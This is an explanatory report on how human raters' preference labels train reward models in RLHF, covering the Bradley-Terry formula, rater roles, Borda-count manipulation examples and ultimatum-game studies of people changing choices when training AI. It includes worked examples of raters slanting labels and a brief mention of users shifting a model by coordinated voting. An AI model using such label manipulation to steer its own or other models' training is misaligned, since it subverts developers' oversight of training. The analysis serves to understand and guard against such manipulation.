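# Modeling preference raters as communicators in reinforcement learning from human feedback

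## What a preference label is and the ways to read it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ChatGPT made famous, trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better. A second model learns from many such records to score answers roughly as people would, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places the method's early uses in control problems, where researchers wondered whether simple preferences could stand in for a goal that nobody could write down.

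The literature calls people who compare answers annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. This report uses "rater" for all of them and for users who give feedback. A *preference label* is a rater's recorded choice between two answers, and developers usually treat it as a somewhat noisy report of what the rater thought of them. But a rater who knows that the label will train a model can also consider how it will affect the model. The rater may then make the same choice to report an opinion, teach the model, cast a vote or obey instructions, and a developer who mistakes one of these purposes for another trains the model toward the wrong thing.

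### From two answers to a trained model

Developers begin with a language model that already follows instructions. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks one, sometimes with a strength such as "slightly better" or "much better". If several raters saw the same pair, someone has to combine their choices, for instance by majority vote. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists this as a separate step, and it determines what happens to any disagreement among the raters.

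Developers then use the labels to train a *reward model*, usually another language model with one extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, the score. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce the rating scale to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards how strongly the rater preferred one answer. Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank at larger scale.

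The last step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Because the score only approximates what people want, developers also keep the policy close to its starting point so that it doesn't drift toward answers that score well but read badly. Some methods, most famously Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the labels. These methods still need a theory of how a label relates to the two answers, and DPO uses the usual one.

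### The standard formula and the rater it assumes

The usual theory is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 0.73, so raters should choose A about 73 times in 100. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

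In training, the developer has the labels and wants the scores, so the formula is used in reverse. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the less expected label, B, changes the scores nearly three times as much. If 100 raters label one pair and 73 of them choose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1, so the size of the gap reflects how the raters split.

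Nothing in the arithmetic shows why a rater chose as they did. That assumption sits one level down, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring it into the open. Their framework is theoretical and comes from robotics. It treats any piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, together with a "grounding", a rule that maps each option to the behavior it stands for. When someone switches a robot off, for example, the off button stands for whatever the robot had done so far, followed by standing still. In a comparison the options are the two behaviors on the screen, and each stands for itself. The person then picks option A with probability

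exp(β·r(A)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B)))

where β measures how reliably they pick the better one. At β = 0 they toss a coin; as β grows they almost never slip. Set β to 1, divide top and bottom by exp(β·r(A)), and the Bradley-Terry formula comes out.

So the formula can describe a careless rater, but not one who uses labels to influence training. A rater who is thinking about training chooses between the model that will follow from a label for answer A and the model that will follow from a label for answer B. No positive value of β can account for this, because lowering β brings the predicted choices closer to an even split but always leaves the better answer with more than half. If raters deliberately and regularly pick the answer they think is worse, a model built on the formula can only fit their labels by giving that answer the higher score.

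Such a model is a *literal reward model* because it treats every label as the rater's judgment of which output is better. The same reading appears outside mathematical models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues for preserving disagreement among raters, still describes the purpose of a preference dataset as capturing human judgments about which outputs are better.

### One pair, four raters

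Suppose a user asks how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. Answer A is 300 words long. It gives the average as 8 minutes 19 seconds and explains why the figure changes over the year. Answer B reads "About eight minutes." The rater thinks A is slightly better because it is more accurate, but she also finds it longer than necessary. The label she gives depends on what she thinks her job is.

The formula describes a *literal rater*, who follows her own judgment of the two answers, with some noise. She picks A most of the time but may pick B when she is tired. A different literal rater, who prefers the short answer, would pick B even when she isn't tired.

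A *teaching rater* picks the label that will best help the learner infer what she values. The two answers differ by nineteen seconds in accuracy and by almost 300 words in length, so a learner that gets a label for A may well attribute it to length. She has already labeled plenty of pairs that show she values accuracy, but none that show she dislikes padding, so she picks B. If she had labeled different pairs before, A would have taught the learner more. Her label for B is a *misreport* because it deliberately differs from her judgment of the pair, although she doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

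The *strategic rater* picks whichever label moves the trained model toward what she wants, even when it misstates her judgment. She believes that other raters are too easily impressed by long answers and that the model is becoming wordy, so she picks B, the short answer, here and in every similar pair to offset their labels. She may do this even when the short answer omits something she thinks is important. She would rather the developer overestimated how much she cares about brevity, because she expects other raters to push the model toward longer answers, whereas the teaching rater would be glad if the developer knew exactly how much she cares. If the strategic rater were the only rater and the learner interpreted her labels correctly, she would have much less reason to exaggerate.

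A *compliant rater* gives the label she thinks her employer wants or the guidelines call for, largely regardless of her own opinion of the answers. She picks A if the guidelines put accuracy above everything, and B if they tell her to mark down padding. Some developers have wanted this kind of rater. Coyne points to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 system, whose designers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and screened prospective raters for agreement with their own rankings. In a study the same year, Anthropic mostly let its raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter them by agreement.

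The reward model receives only the label B, whichever of these people chose it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 raters label the pair and all think A is better by a gap of 0.4. If they are all literal, about 60 choose A and 40 choose B, and the reward model recovers the gap of 0.4. If 20 of them are instead strategic and all choose B, the remaining 80 supply about 48 labels for A and 32 for B. The totals are then 48 for A and 52 for B, and the fitted gap is ln(48/52), or about −0.08. The literal reward model now ranks B, the short answer, higher, even though all 100 raters think A, the long one, is better.

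The same rater may fit more than one heading, for example by following the guidelines on medical questions and her own taste on poems. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional crowdworkers follow their instructions or their own values. The wording of the task probably affects how raters answer. Coyne argues that a rater told only to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, her own sense of the words or the community's. And if a developer asks whether the system *should* be able to produce an output, a rater who considers how her answer will affect the model is doing what she was asked.

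The idea that feedback is a message came from research on how people train animals and robots. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) wrote learning algorithms that treat a trainer's rewards as signals whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had online workers train a virtual dog to cross a grid, and found that feedback on the same step depended on the dog's earlier behavior. On a scale from −50 to 50, it averaged +9.8 after bad behavior, −18.3 after passable behavior and −10.8 after good behavior. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compared two accounts of reward. Under the reinforcement account, an owner should not give a dog a biscuit for every step toward the house, because the dog will walk back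 and forth along the path forever to get more biscuits. Under the communication account, this loop is not a problem because the biscuit just means "right step". Across three sets of experiments, people leaned strongly toward communication. However, they were training virtual dogs and simple learning algorithms, and none of them was comparing two texts. The results give reason to suspect that language-model raters do something similar, but don't establish it.

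### Who supplies the labels in 2026

Paid contractors are still the main human source of preference labels. Lambert writes that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular language models. A developer typically hires a vendor, they agree on long written instructions full of corner cases, and the labels arrive in weekly batches. A contract of around $500,000, which he considers small, might run for six weeks. Anthropic states in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The statement doesn't include the number of workers or their instructions.

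Some raters are experts in the field they judge, but there is little public data on them. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preferences and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer) as the two dominant forms of supervision where no program can check the answer. It also notes a shortage of data in which the same experts supply both for the same tasks. Without such data, it is hard to tell whether an expert's choice between two answers matches the criteria the expert would write down.

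Users can also contribute training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), also for Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. Under another heading, it explains that chats and coding sessions may enter training when a user sends feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise allows it. It does not link this feedback to the preference data, so it is unclear whether a thumbs-up is ever used as a preference label.

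Language models can also act as judges and compare the answers themselves. According to Coyne, early studies found that models trained on AI rankings score about as well on benchmarks as those trained on human rankings, or better, and that AI rankings cost much less. Researchers now use AI judges routinely. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label pairs of answers because few existing datasets have enough raters per pair to estimate how opinion divides. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) went further and used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard for training both smaller judges and policies. These are research set-ups, and they do not show what the large laboratories do in production.

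Lambert writes that academic work finds AI-made preference data performs comparably to human data, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat". For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, developers increasingly train on that check instead of a rater's label. Raters therefore have the most influence on style, tone and other matters of judgment, where they are also most likely to have wishes of their own.

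People's choices also affect preference labels indirectly, through LLM judges trained on those choices. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) trains two open models as judges on examples that each contain a prompt, two responses, a preference label and a person's one- or two-sentence explanation of the label. If a rater slanted a label, a judge trained on it may repeat the slant when it labels pairs that no person reads.

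## Whether raters have a reason and the means to steer the model

A rater can steer a model only if a false label gets her something she wants and her labels influence training enough to change the model. Whether a label chosen for its effect is false depends on the job, though, because developers sometimes ask raters to choose labels that way.

### What developers ask raters to do

Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater can have and finds that developers rarely say which one they mean. In the role he calls *extension*, the developer's staff know what they want from the model but don't have time to judge every pair, so they hire people to judge as they would. If the staff think a label is wrong, they can simply overrule it, since its only purpose was to match their opinion.

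In the *evidence* role, raters know something that the staff don't. They may know a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. A developer who disagrees with their labels therefore has a reason to reconsider.

The *authority* role gives raters a say because of who they are. Coyne imagines a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group whose choices on contested questions give the developer a reason to comply even if it still disagrees. He thinks a single rater lacks this authority and that the developer has to agree to the arrangement.

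An honest label means something different in each role. A rater in the extension role is honest if she gives her best guess at what the staff would choose, regardless of her own taste. In the evidence role, she is honest if she reports her own judgment, or her own estimate of what other people think, and a label she picks for its effect on the model spoils the evidence. A developer that grants raters authority invites them to decide how the model should behave, so they can hardly avoid thinking about their labels' effect. They can still cheat, as legislators can, by voting against their second choice to help their first.

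The roles also need different checks. A developer who wants extension can compare each rater's labels with "gold" labels from its own staff and drop the raters who diverge. Coyne points out that this makes no sense when the developer wants to know what a community thinks, or has handed over a decision, because disagreement is then part of the answer. He considers mixing extension and authority inconsistent, since choosing raters who agree with the staff removes the independence that gave them authority. A developer who gives raters more freedom therefore also gives up its easiest way of noticing a slanted label.

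Coyne would choose the raters' role by subject. The company may decide for itself whether its model sounds excited or neutral, so extension suits questions of tone. He recommends authority for political controversies and evidence for medical facts.

### How OpenAI chose and guided InstructGPT's raters

OpenAI's InstructGPT is an example of extension in practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a screening test that OpenAI gave applicants, keeping those who did well. One part of the test compared their rankings with the researchers', and Coyne reports a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. In other parts, researchers scored applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts, and applicants rated their own ability to recognize sensitive speech about different groups. Coyne thinks the self-rating belongs to the evidence role, because it concerns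 what an applicant can see that the researchers might miss. Even so, an applicant who wanted the job had good reason to think about what the researchers would say.

OpenAI continued to guide the raters after hiring them by training them on the project, writing detailed instructions for each task and answering their questions in a shared chat room. In its public account of the work, OpenAI says the procedure aligns its models with the preferences of both the raters and the researchers, who guided the raters through "written instructions, direct feedback on specific examples, and informal conversations".

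Instructions like these can reverse a label. For cases where the criteria conflicted, OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. Answer A explains how, and answer B declines. A rater who follows the instructions picks A for training and B for evaluation, even if her own opinion of the two answers is the same both times. A literal reward model would treat either label as her own judgment.

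OpenAI had guided raters in this way before. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), its researchers gave the labeling company Scale AI instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had made themselves. They later found that they agreed with Scale's raters 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% of the time on summaries. The raters were picking the best of four texts, so guessing would have given 25%. A hundred examples evidently left the raters plenty of room for their own views, or for error. The researchers treated the low agreement as a quality control problem. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) likewise gives high agreement as an example of what distinguishes a well-performing rater, though a rater with unusual but sincere opinions would score badly on this measure.

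It is harder to say how much the pressure changes raters' choices. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. If screening had produced raters who all imitated the researchers, one would expect the screened group to agree more often. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI hired the second group to see whether the model would please other people, not to test the screening. Raters may also have had no single opinion to imitate, since researchers in an earlier summarization project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

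The figures don't pair raters' labels with their private opinions, so they can't show how often raters labeled against their own views. They do show why a developer shouldn't assume that a label expresses the rater's own intent. If raters follow the guidelines, a developer that thinks it is learning what people value may be learning what its own guidelines say. Guidance can affect labels even when the developer wants independent views. Coyne notes that Anthropic gave its raters a lot of freedom in 2022 but also ran a Slack channel to discuss hard cases, which would have mixed the staff's judgments with the raters'.

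### What a rater can gain from a false label

A compliant rater misreports to satisfy her employer. A strategic rater needs a different reason, and in the simplest case she has none. If five raters label one pair of answers, and each is sure which she prefers, a rater who picks the answer she likes less only helps that answer.

When raters waver, they can steer the reward model by exaggerating how sure they are. Suppose 100 raters compare A and B. Fifty lean toward A and 50 toward B, and each picks her favorite 60% of the time. The labels split 50 to 50, and the reward model gives both answers the same score. Now suppose the A camp decides to pick A every time, even when B looks better to them. A gets 50 labels from its own camp and 20 from the other, so the split becomes 70 to 30 and the fitted reward gap becomes ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

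With three or more answers, even raters who never waver can gain. The reason lies in how the standard method combines people who disagree, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out. They use the name *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but that the reward model never gets to see. The rater's identity is usually hidden context, and so are her instructions if the developer pools labels that people gave under different ones. The authors prove that the standard method then ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule in which a candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. The equivalent for labels is an answer's average success against all the answers in the set:

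BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum, over every answer b, of P(a preferred to b)

Here n is the number of answers, and P is the share of all raters' labels that favor a over b. P is one half when an answer is compared with itself. By the theorem, the reward model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) is larger than BC(b).

The proof starts from the scores that minimize the training loss. At the minimum, the slope of the loss is zero, which means that for each answer, the model's predicted win probabilities against all its rivals add up to the same total as the shares of labels it actually won against them. Suppose the model scores a above b. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that a does better than b against any third answer, and that a beats b more than half the time. The predicted total is therefore higher for a, and because predicted and actual totals match, a must also have won more in the labels.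 The paper adds a small penalty on large scores so that a solution always exists, and the ranking stays the same.

The theorem requires unlimited labels, pairs that the developer draws uniformly at random from a fixed set of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. No real pipeline meets these conditions. Labels are limited, the answers are whatever the policy writes, and a neural network can't score one text without affecting its scores for similar ones. The paper also includes a small simulation in which a hidden coin toss changed the value of some options, and the learned scores stayed close to the Borda count. This supports the mathematics, but the simulation is very different from training a reward model on thousands of conversations.

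A small election shows how a rater can use the rule. Five raters each label all three pairs of the answers A, B and C, which makes 15 labels. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, A, C. An answer gets one point for each label it wins, so A gets 8, B gets 7 and C gets 0.

Now the two raters who prefer B claim that their order is B, C, A. They still truthfully pick B over both A and C, so only their labels for A against C are false. These two false labels out of 15 lower A's score to 6 and raise C's to 2, so B wins with the same 7 points it had before.

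| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 8 | 7 | 0 | A |
| Two raters put C above A | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |

The reward model's scores follow the same order as the points. With honest labels, it scores A about 0.41 above B, and C far below both. With the two false labels, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A, and C about 1.24 below A. The model then predicts that a rater would choose B over A 58% of the time, although three of the five raters chose A over B and nobody lied about that pair. This happens because the model uses the same score for A in comparisons with both B and C. When two of the five labels favor C over A, lowering A's score improves the fit, and A's score falls below B's.

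Putting A last also lets B win with fewer supporters. If everyone is honest, B needs the support of more than half of the raters. If B's supporters put A last, just over a third is enough. The share falls further as more answers that everybody thinks are worse than A and B are added. With n answers, B needs just over 1/n of the raters, so a little more than a tenth would be enough with ten answers. But those raters would have to put A below eight answers they know are worse, and someone who checks labels by hand might notice.

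The trick can also backfire. Suppose the two raters have misjudged the other three, one of whom ranks the answers A, C, B and two of whom rank them C, A, B. If the pair rank honestly, A wins with 6 points, ahead of C with 5 and B with 4. If they put A last, as before, their least favorite answer, C, wins with 7. The three supporters of A in the first example could also retaliate by claiming to rank the answers A, C, B. A would then win again, and C, which all five raters think is worst, would finish ahead of B.

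Some raters would have a sympathetic reason to try it anyway. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but a minority badly need to hear about it. A choice between two answers doesn't record how much the choice matters, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out, even though including it would do more good overall. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Ratings of how strong each preference is could help, but most developers discard them before training. A low-income student who understood this might well decide that labeling honestly was a mistake.

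None of this comes from observing raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues present the incentive to misreport as a key implication of their theorem, but they take it from the literature on voting and don't test it. They do offer a remedy for hidden context in general, which estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one. In their review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) go further and describe raters as strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule. That claim is about what would benefit raters, and it assumes they have worked out a rule that many developers don't know they are using. An and Du also relay a warning against applying voting theorems too directly, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endless answers and changes while the labels are still coming in.

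Another theoretical result limits the incentive to misreport. Economists call a procedure strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies that standard to training on preference labels. Standard training isn't strategyproof when raters waver, because they can exaggerate, as the A camp did above. But *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that training approaches a strategyproof rule in the limit where every rater always picks her favorite and can lie only about which answer that is. The rule is a form of what voting theory calls "voting by issues", which settles each question separately, so a rater can't gain on one question by answering another falsely.

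This seems to contradict the election with five raters, who never wavered either. The results probably differ because winning is defined differently in the two analyses. In the election, the raters care only about which answer comes first, and a false label about A and C changes the contest between A and B. The same lie is useless when raters care about many separate questions and the outcome on each depends only on the labels for that question. Training a language model resembles both cases. Its developers collect labels on thousands of unrelated prompts, but they fit one reward model to all of them, so a slant toward short answers on one prompt can affect the score of short answers on every prompt.

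### Who could steer, and who would want to

The arithmetic suggests four things that a strategic rater needs:

- She disagrees with the other raters, or with the people who wrote the guidelines. If everyone wanted the same model, honest labels would produce it.
- She cares how the model turns out, enough to spend effort on it and perhaps risk her job.
- She has some idea of how the developer combines labels and of what other raters will choose. Without it she may end up promoting the answer she likes least.
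- Her labels, together with those of people who want the same thing, make up a large enough share of the labels on the matter she cares about.

A teaching rater only has to believe that the learner would infer the wrong thing from a straightforward label, and she can believe this without disagreeing with anyone.

Contract raters disagree with each other. InstructGPT's raters disagreed on more than a quarter of their shared comparisons, although some of those disagreements must have come from carelessness or near-ties. It is less obvious that contract raters have a reason to care about the resulting model. A contractor earns money by rating, may never use the finished model, and can lose the work if her labels differ too much from what the researchers expect. She usually learns how to judge an answer but may hear little about what happens to her labels.

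OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on roughly 33,000 prompts, so a rater who labeled 300 of them would have supplied about 1% of the data, far too little to change the model's general style. But perhaps only ten of the 33,000 prompts concerned the politics of her own country, and she may have labeled four of those. A rater with strong feelings about a narrow subject could therefore influence the model on that subject, if the reward model treats it separately. For most of the work, though, her incentives favor compliance, so a developer who worries about misreports should look first for raters who guess at the approved answer.

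Experts, by contrast, may have both a reason and the means to steer the model. A developer hires a cardiologist because its own staff can't judge answers about heart disease, which is Coyne's evidence role, so the staff also have no reliable gold labels to check her against. Few people may be labeling in her field, which would give each a large share of the labels. She probably has professional opinions that her colleagues dispute, and she may expect patients to act on what the model tells them. Suppose she thinks chatbots are too ready to suggest changes to medication. She might rate a correct and direct answer below a vaguer one that sends the user to a doctor, because she fears what the model will do with the next, harder question. She would meet most of the conditions on the list, and an expert who designs studies could probably work out the rest. However, an expert may value her reputation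 for accuracy, and comparing her ratings with a second expert's would expose a consistent slant. I am inferring all of this from her position, since the public data on expert raters is too thin to show whether any of them behave this way.

Chatbot users who press the feedback buttons are easier to study because researchers can ask them. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They recruited these users through their own social media accounts, online forums, a Discord server and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Of these users, 76% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 63% had asked ChatGPT to try again and rated the second answer against the first. Only 29% had written comments. More than half of those who used the thumbs said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. That frequency seems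 remarkably high, and it is based entirely on their memory.

The survey asked about motives, but only of the 152 people who had written comments. They could select several reasons and then had to name the main one. Cooper and Zafiroglu gave one point for each selection and two more for the main reason:

| Reason for giving feedback | Points |
|---|---|
| To help AI develop | 159 |
| To comment on their own use of ChatGPT | 94 |
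| To point out a bug or other technical fault | 74 |
| To propose additions or changes | 73 |
| To raise a social or ethical worry | 32 |
| Other | 15 |

When asked which feedback was most useful, the same people mostly mentioned bugs, wrong information, and the speed and quality of the answers. They mentioned harmful or biased answers less often. They seem to be reporting problems, much as a literal reward model assumes. Many of them also wanted to contribute to the technology, so they thought their feedback would have an effect. That is compatible with honest reporting, teaching and steering, and the survey had no option that would distinguish between these. It did not list making ChatGPT agree with the respondent more as a reason for giving feedback, and few might have admitted to that reason if it had.

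Cooper and Zafiroglu think the buttons themselves cause this narrow focus, because the interface takes quick verdicts from one person at a time and gives users no way to discuss an answer or give feedback as a group. They may be right, but people may also just care more about whether the answer works. Cooper and Zafiroglu say their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users in general. More than three quarters were under 35, and 41% had already used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. Such people are more likely than most to know that feedback can train a model, so this sample would have been a good place to find steering if it were a common and openly held motive in 2023. The motives of the much larger group who pressed a thumb and wrote nothing remain unknown.

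Users meet some of the conditions. They disagree about plenty of things and, unlike contractors, they use the product themselves. Their feedback can also reach a reward model. OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, along with other comparisons, to train GPT-4 to make things up less often. But users know little about what happens to their feedback. Only 11% of those who wrote comments had heard anything back from OpenAI, and nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that it had dealt with their concerns. The Borda arithmetic also doesn't carry over directly to thumbs-up ratings, because each one rates a single answer instead of comparing two. By May 2024, however, ChatGPT was also sometimes asking users to choose between two answers, which does produce a preference label.

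An ordinary user contributes a tiny share of this feedback and has no easy way to find others who want the same change. A malicious user may put in far more effort, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in experiments that such users can shift a model's behavior by voting on its answers. It is an open question whether other users would choose differently just because they know their choices will train an AI.

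## Testing whether people change their answers when they know they train an AI

Psychologists have tested this with a bargaining game, though apparently not yet with chatbot answers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if she rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total, even though accepting any offer above zero would earn them more money. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the game to test whether people become less willing to accept low offers when they know an AI learns from their choices.

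### Giving up money to train an AI

Their first experiment had 213 participants from Prolific. In each of 24 rounds, a partner offered them between $1 and $6 out of $10, and they accepted or rejected the offer. The screen identified the partner as an AI in half of the rounds and as another person in the rest. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session within a few weeks. In every round, this group also saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI". The 103 controls knew about the follow-up session but were not told about training.

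Participants had very little money at stake. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents. If all six amounts came up equally often, someone who rejected every offer of $3 or less gave up 5 cents on average.

The training group rejected more of these low offers, which the researchers classed as unfair, and treated offers of $4 to $6 much as the controls did. The paper plots the acceptance rates without printing them, but its test statistics imply how large the difference was. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread between individuals. For unfair offers the paper gives t = 2.62, so

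d ≈ 2.62 × √(1/110 + 1/103) ≈ 0.36

If acceptance rates follow a bell curve, the average person in the training group accepted fewer unfair offers than about 64% of the controls. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the effect size of roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

Selfish participants had a reason to behave this way, because the bonus in the follow-up session would rise to 15%. An AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would then earn them an extra 45 cents in the round that paid out, while rejecting a $2 offer now risked only 10 cents. Kool gave this explanation to TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, saying that people give up a little now so that they can "cash in" later.

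The second experiment tested that explanation by removing the payoff for one group. Again, 127 participants expected to meet the AI they trained. Another 107 knew that only other participants would meet it, and 101 served as controls. Both training groups accepted fewer unfair offers than the controls, and this time they also accepted fewer fair ones. The researchers attribute the difference in fair offers mostly to offers of $4, which are still less than an even split.

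| Training group | Drop in acceptance of unfair offers (d) | Drop in acceptance of fair offers (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, would meet the AI | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| Experiment 2, would meet the AI | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Experiment 2, others would meet the AI | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The effect sizes in the table all come from the paper's t-values, and the negative one is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on unfair offers looks much larger in the second experiment than in the first, even for the group with identical instructions, but chance could account for the gap. In the second experiment, the two training groups differed by only about 0.05. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to about 0.3, so self-interest may still have played some part. But it wasn't necessary, since people gave up money to train an AI that only strangers would meet.

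The effect may not depend on anyone encountering the AI later. TRIADS describes a further version in which participants knew that nobody in the study would encounter the AI after they had trained it, and the results were "remarkably similar". If people were rejecting offers to improve someone's future bargains, the effect should have shrunk.

### Calculation, habit or being watched

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), a larger follow-up, reports five experiments. People again rejected more unfair offers when they thought they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from the training. The researchers then invited them to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers.

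Participants kept rejecting $2 after their choices stopped affecting the AI, which is a problem for the idea that they were calculating. A strategic player would have gone back to accepting it. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behavior had become a habit. People may also like to be consistent, and having turned down $2 on principle once, they would feel foolish taking it the next time.

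In the earlier experiments, the AI learned to make offers, so fairness and self-interest both favored rejecting low ones. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports a more direct test, in which the AI learned to *respond* to offers that participants would make in a later session. Self-interest then favored accepting low offers. A participant who accepted $2 out of $10 would get the $2 and teach the AI that such offers are acceptable, so she could later propose to keep $8 for herself. Across three experiments, the participants who were training an AI rejected unfair offers anyway.

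Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were relying on intuition rather than deliberation. Other research gives this interpretation some support. In *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, 306 people responded to 20 offers and took a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether they stop to question the first answer that comes to mind. Those who scored higher accepted more offers. But when the researchers gave people questionnaires about thinking style in an earlier study, the answers did not predict their decisions. A person can also think hard about an unfair offer and reject it because she wants AI systems to insist on fairness. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence that people weren't maximizing their own money, but weaker evidence that they were relying on intuition.

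The researchers are unsure why participants chose as they did. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a WashU news article about the 2024 experiments, says that the researchers didn't ask them. Kool suggests in the article that the set-up may merely have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

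Participants may also have changed their answers because they felt watched. In the 2023 experiments, only the training groups saw a webcam icon, and they saw it in every round. People who feel observed may want to look principled, whatever happens to the AI. This would explain why it made so little difference who would meet the AI, since both training groups saw the same icon.

Being observed can change people's choices even when those choices have nothing to do with training an AI. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, a 2025 experiment, offered people advice from an AI and paid them only for correct answers. When the advice differed from their own first answer, the control group took it 79% of the time. Participants who knew that a member of the research team would review their use of AI took it 6.9 percentage points less often. As a result, they got more answers wrong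 and earned less. The experiment shows that a study of training needs a control group who feel equally observed, though it doesn't show that the webcam icon caused the rejections in the ultimatum game.

Two newer experiments in *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) make it less likely that a vague awareness of AI is enough to change people's answers. Some participants could choose whether to let their data train an AI and whether to read how it would be used. Most agreed to the training, and most didn't read the details. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. Longer explanations worked no better than short ones.

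This qualifies Treiman's remark in *Role Reversals* (Communications of the ACM) that "simply introducing the idea of AI" was enough to change behavior in the earlier work. Participants in that work got the information in their instructions and a reminder in every round, whereas the readers in the 2026 experiment had chosen to read the notice about data use. People who choose to read such a notice may already care more about fairness, so its content may not explain all of the difference between readers and non-readers.

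### From offers of money to preference labels

These experiments all use games, and none shows that people who rate language-model outputs misreport their preferences. But they undermine the literal reward model's assumption that a choice depends only on the options in front of the person. A person who would otherwise accept $2 may turn it down because she believes an AI is learning from her. A developer who trained on such choices would overestimate how much people dislike low offers when no AI is involved.

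It is hard to guess whether the effect would be larger or smaller in preference labels. A rater usually earns the same whichever answer she picks, so she can change her label without giving up even 5 cents. But a contractor whose labels differ too often from the approved ones can lose her job, a far greater loss than anyone faced in the game. Treiman and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, and they suggest raising the stakes to find the point where people stop training the AI and take the money.

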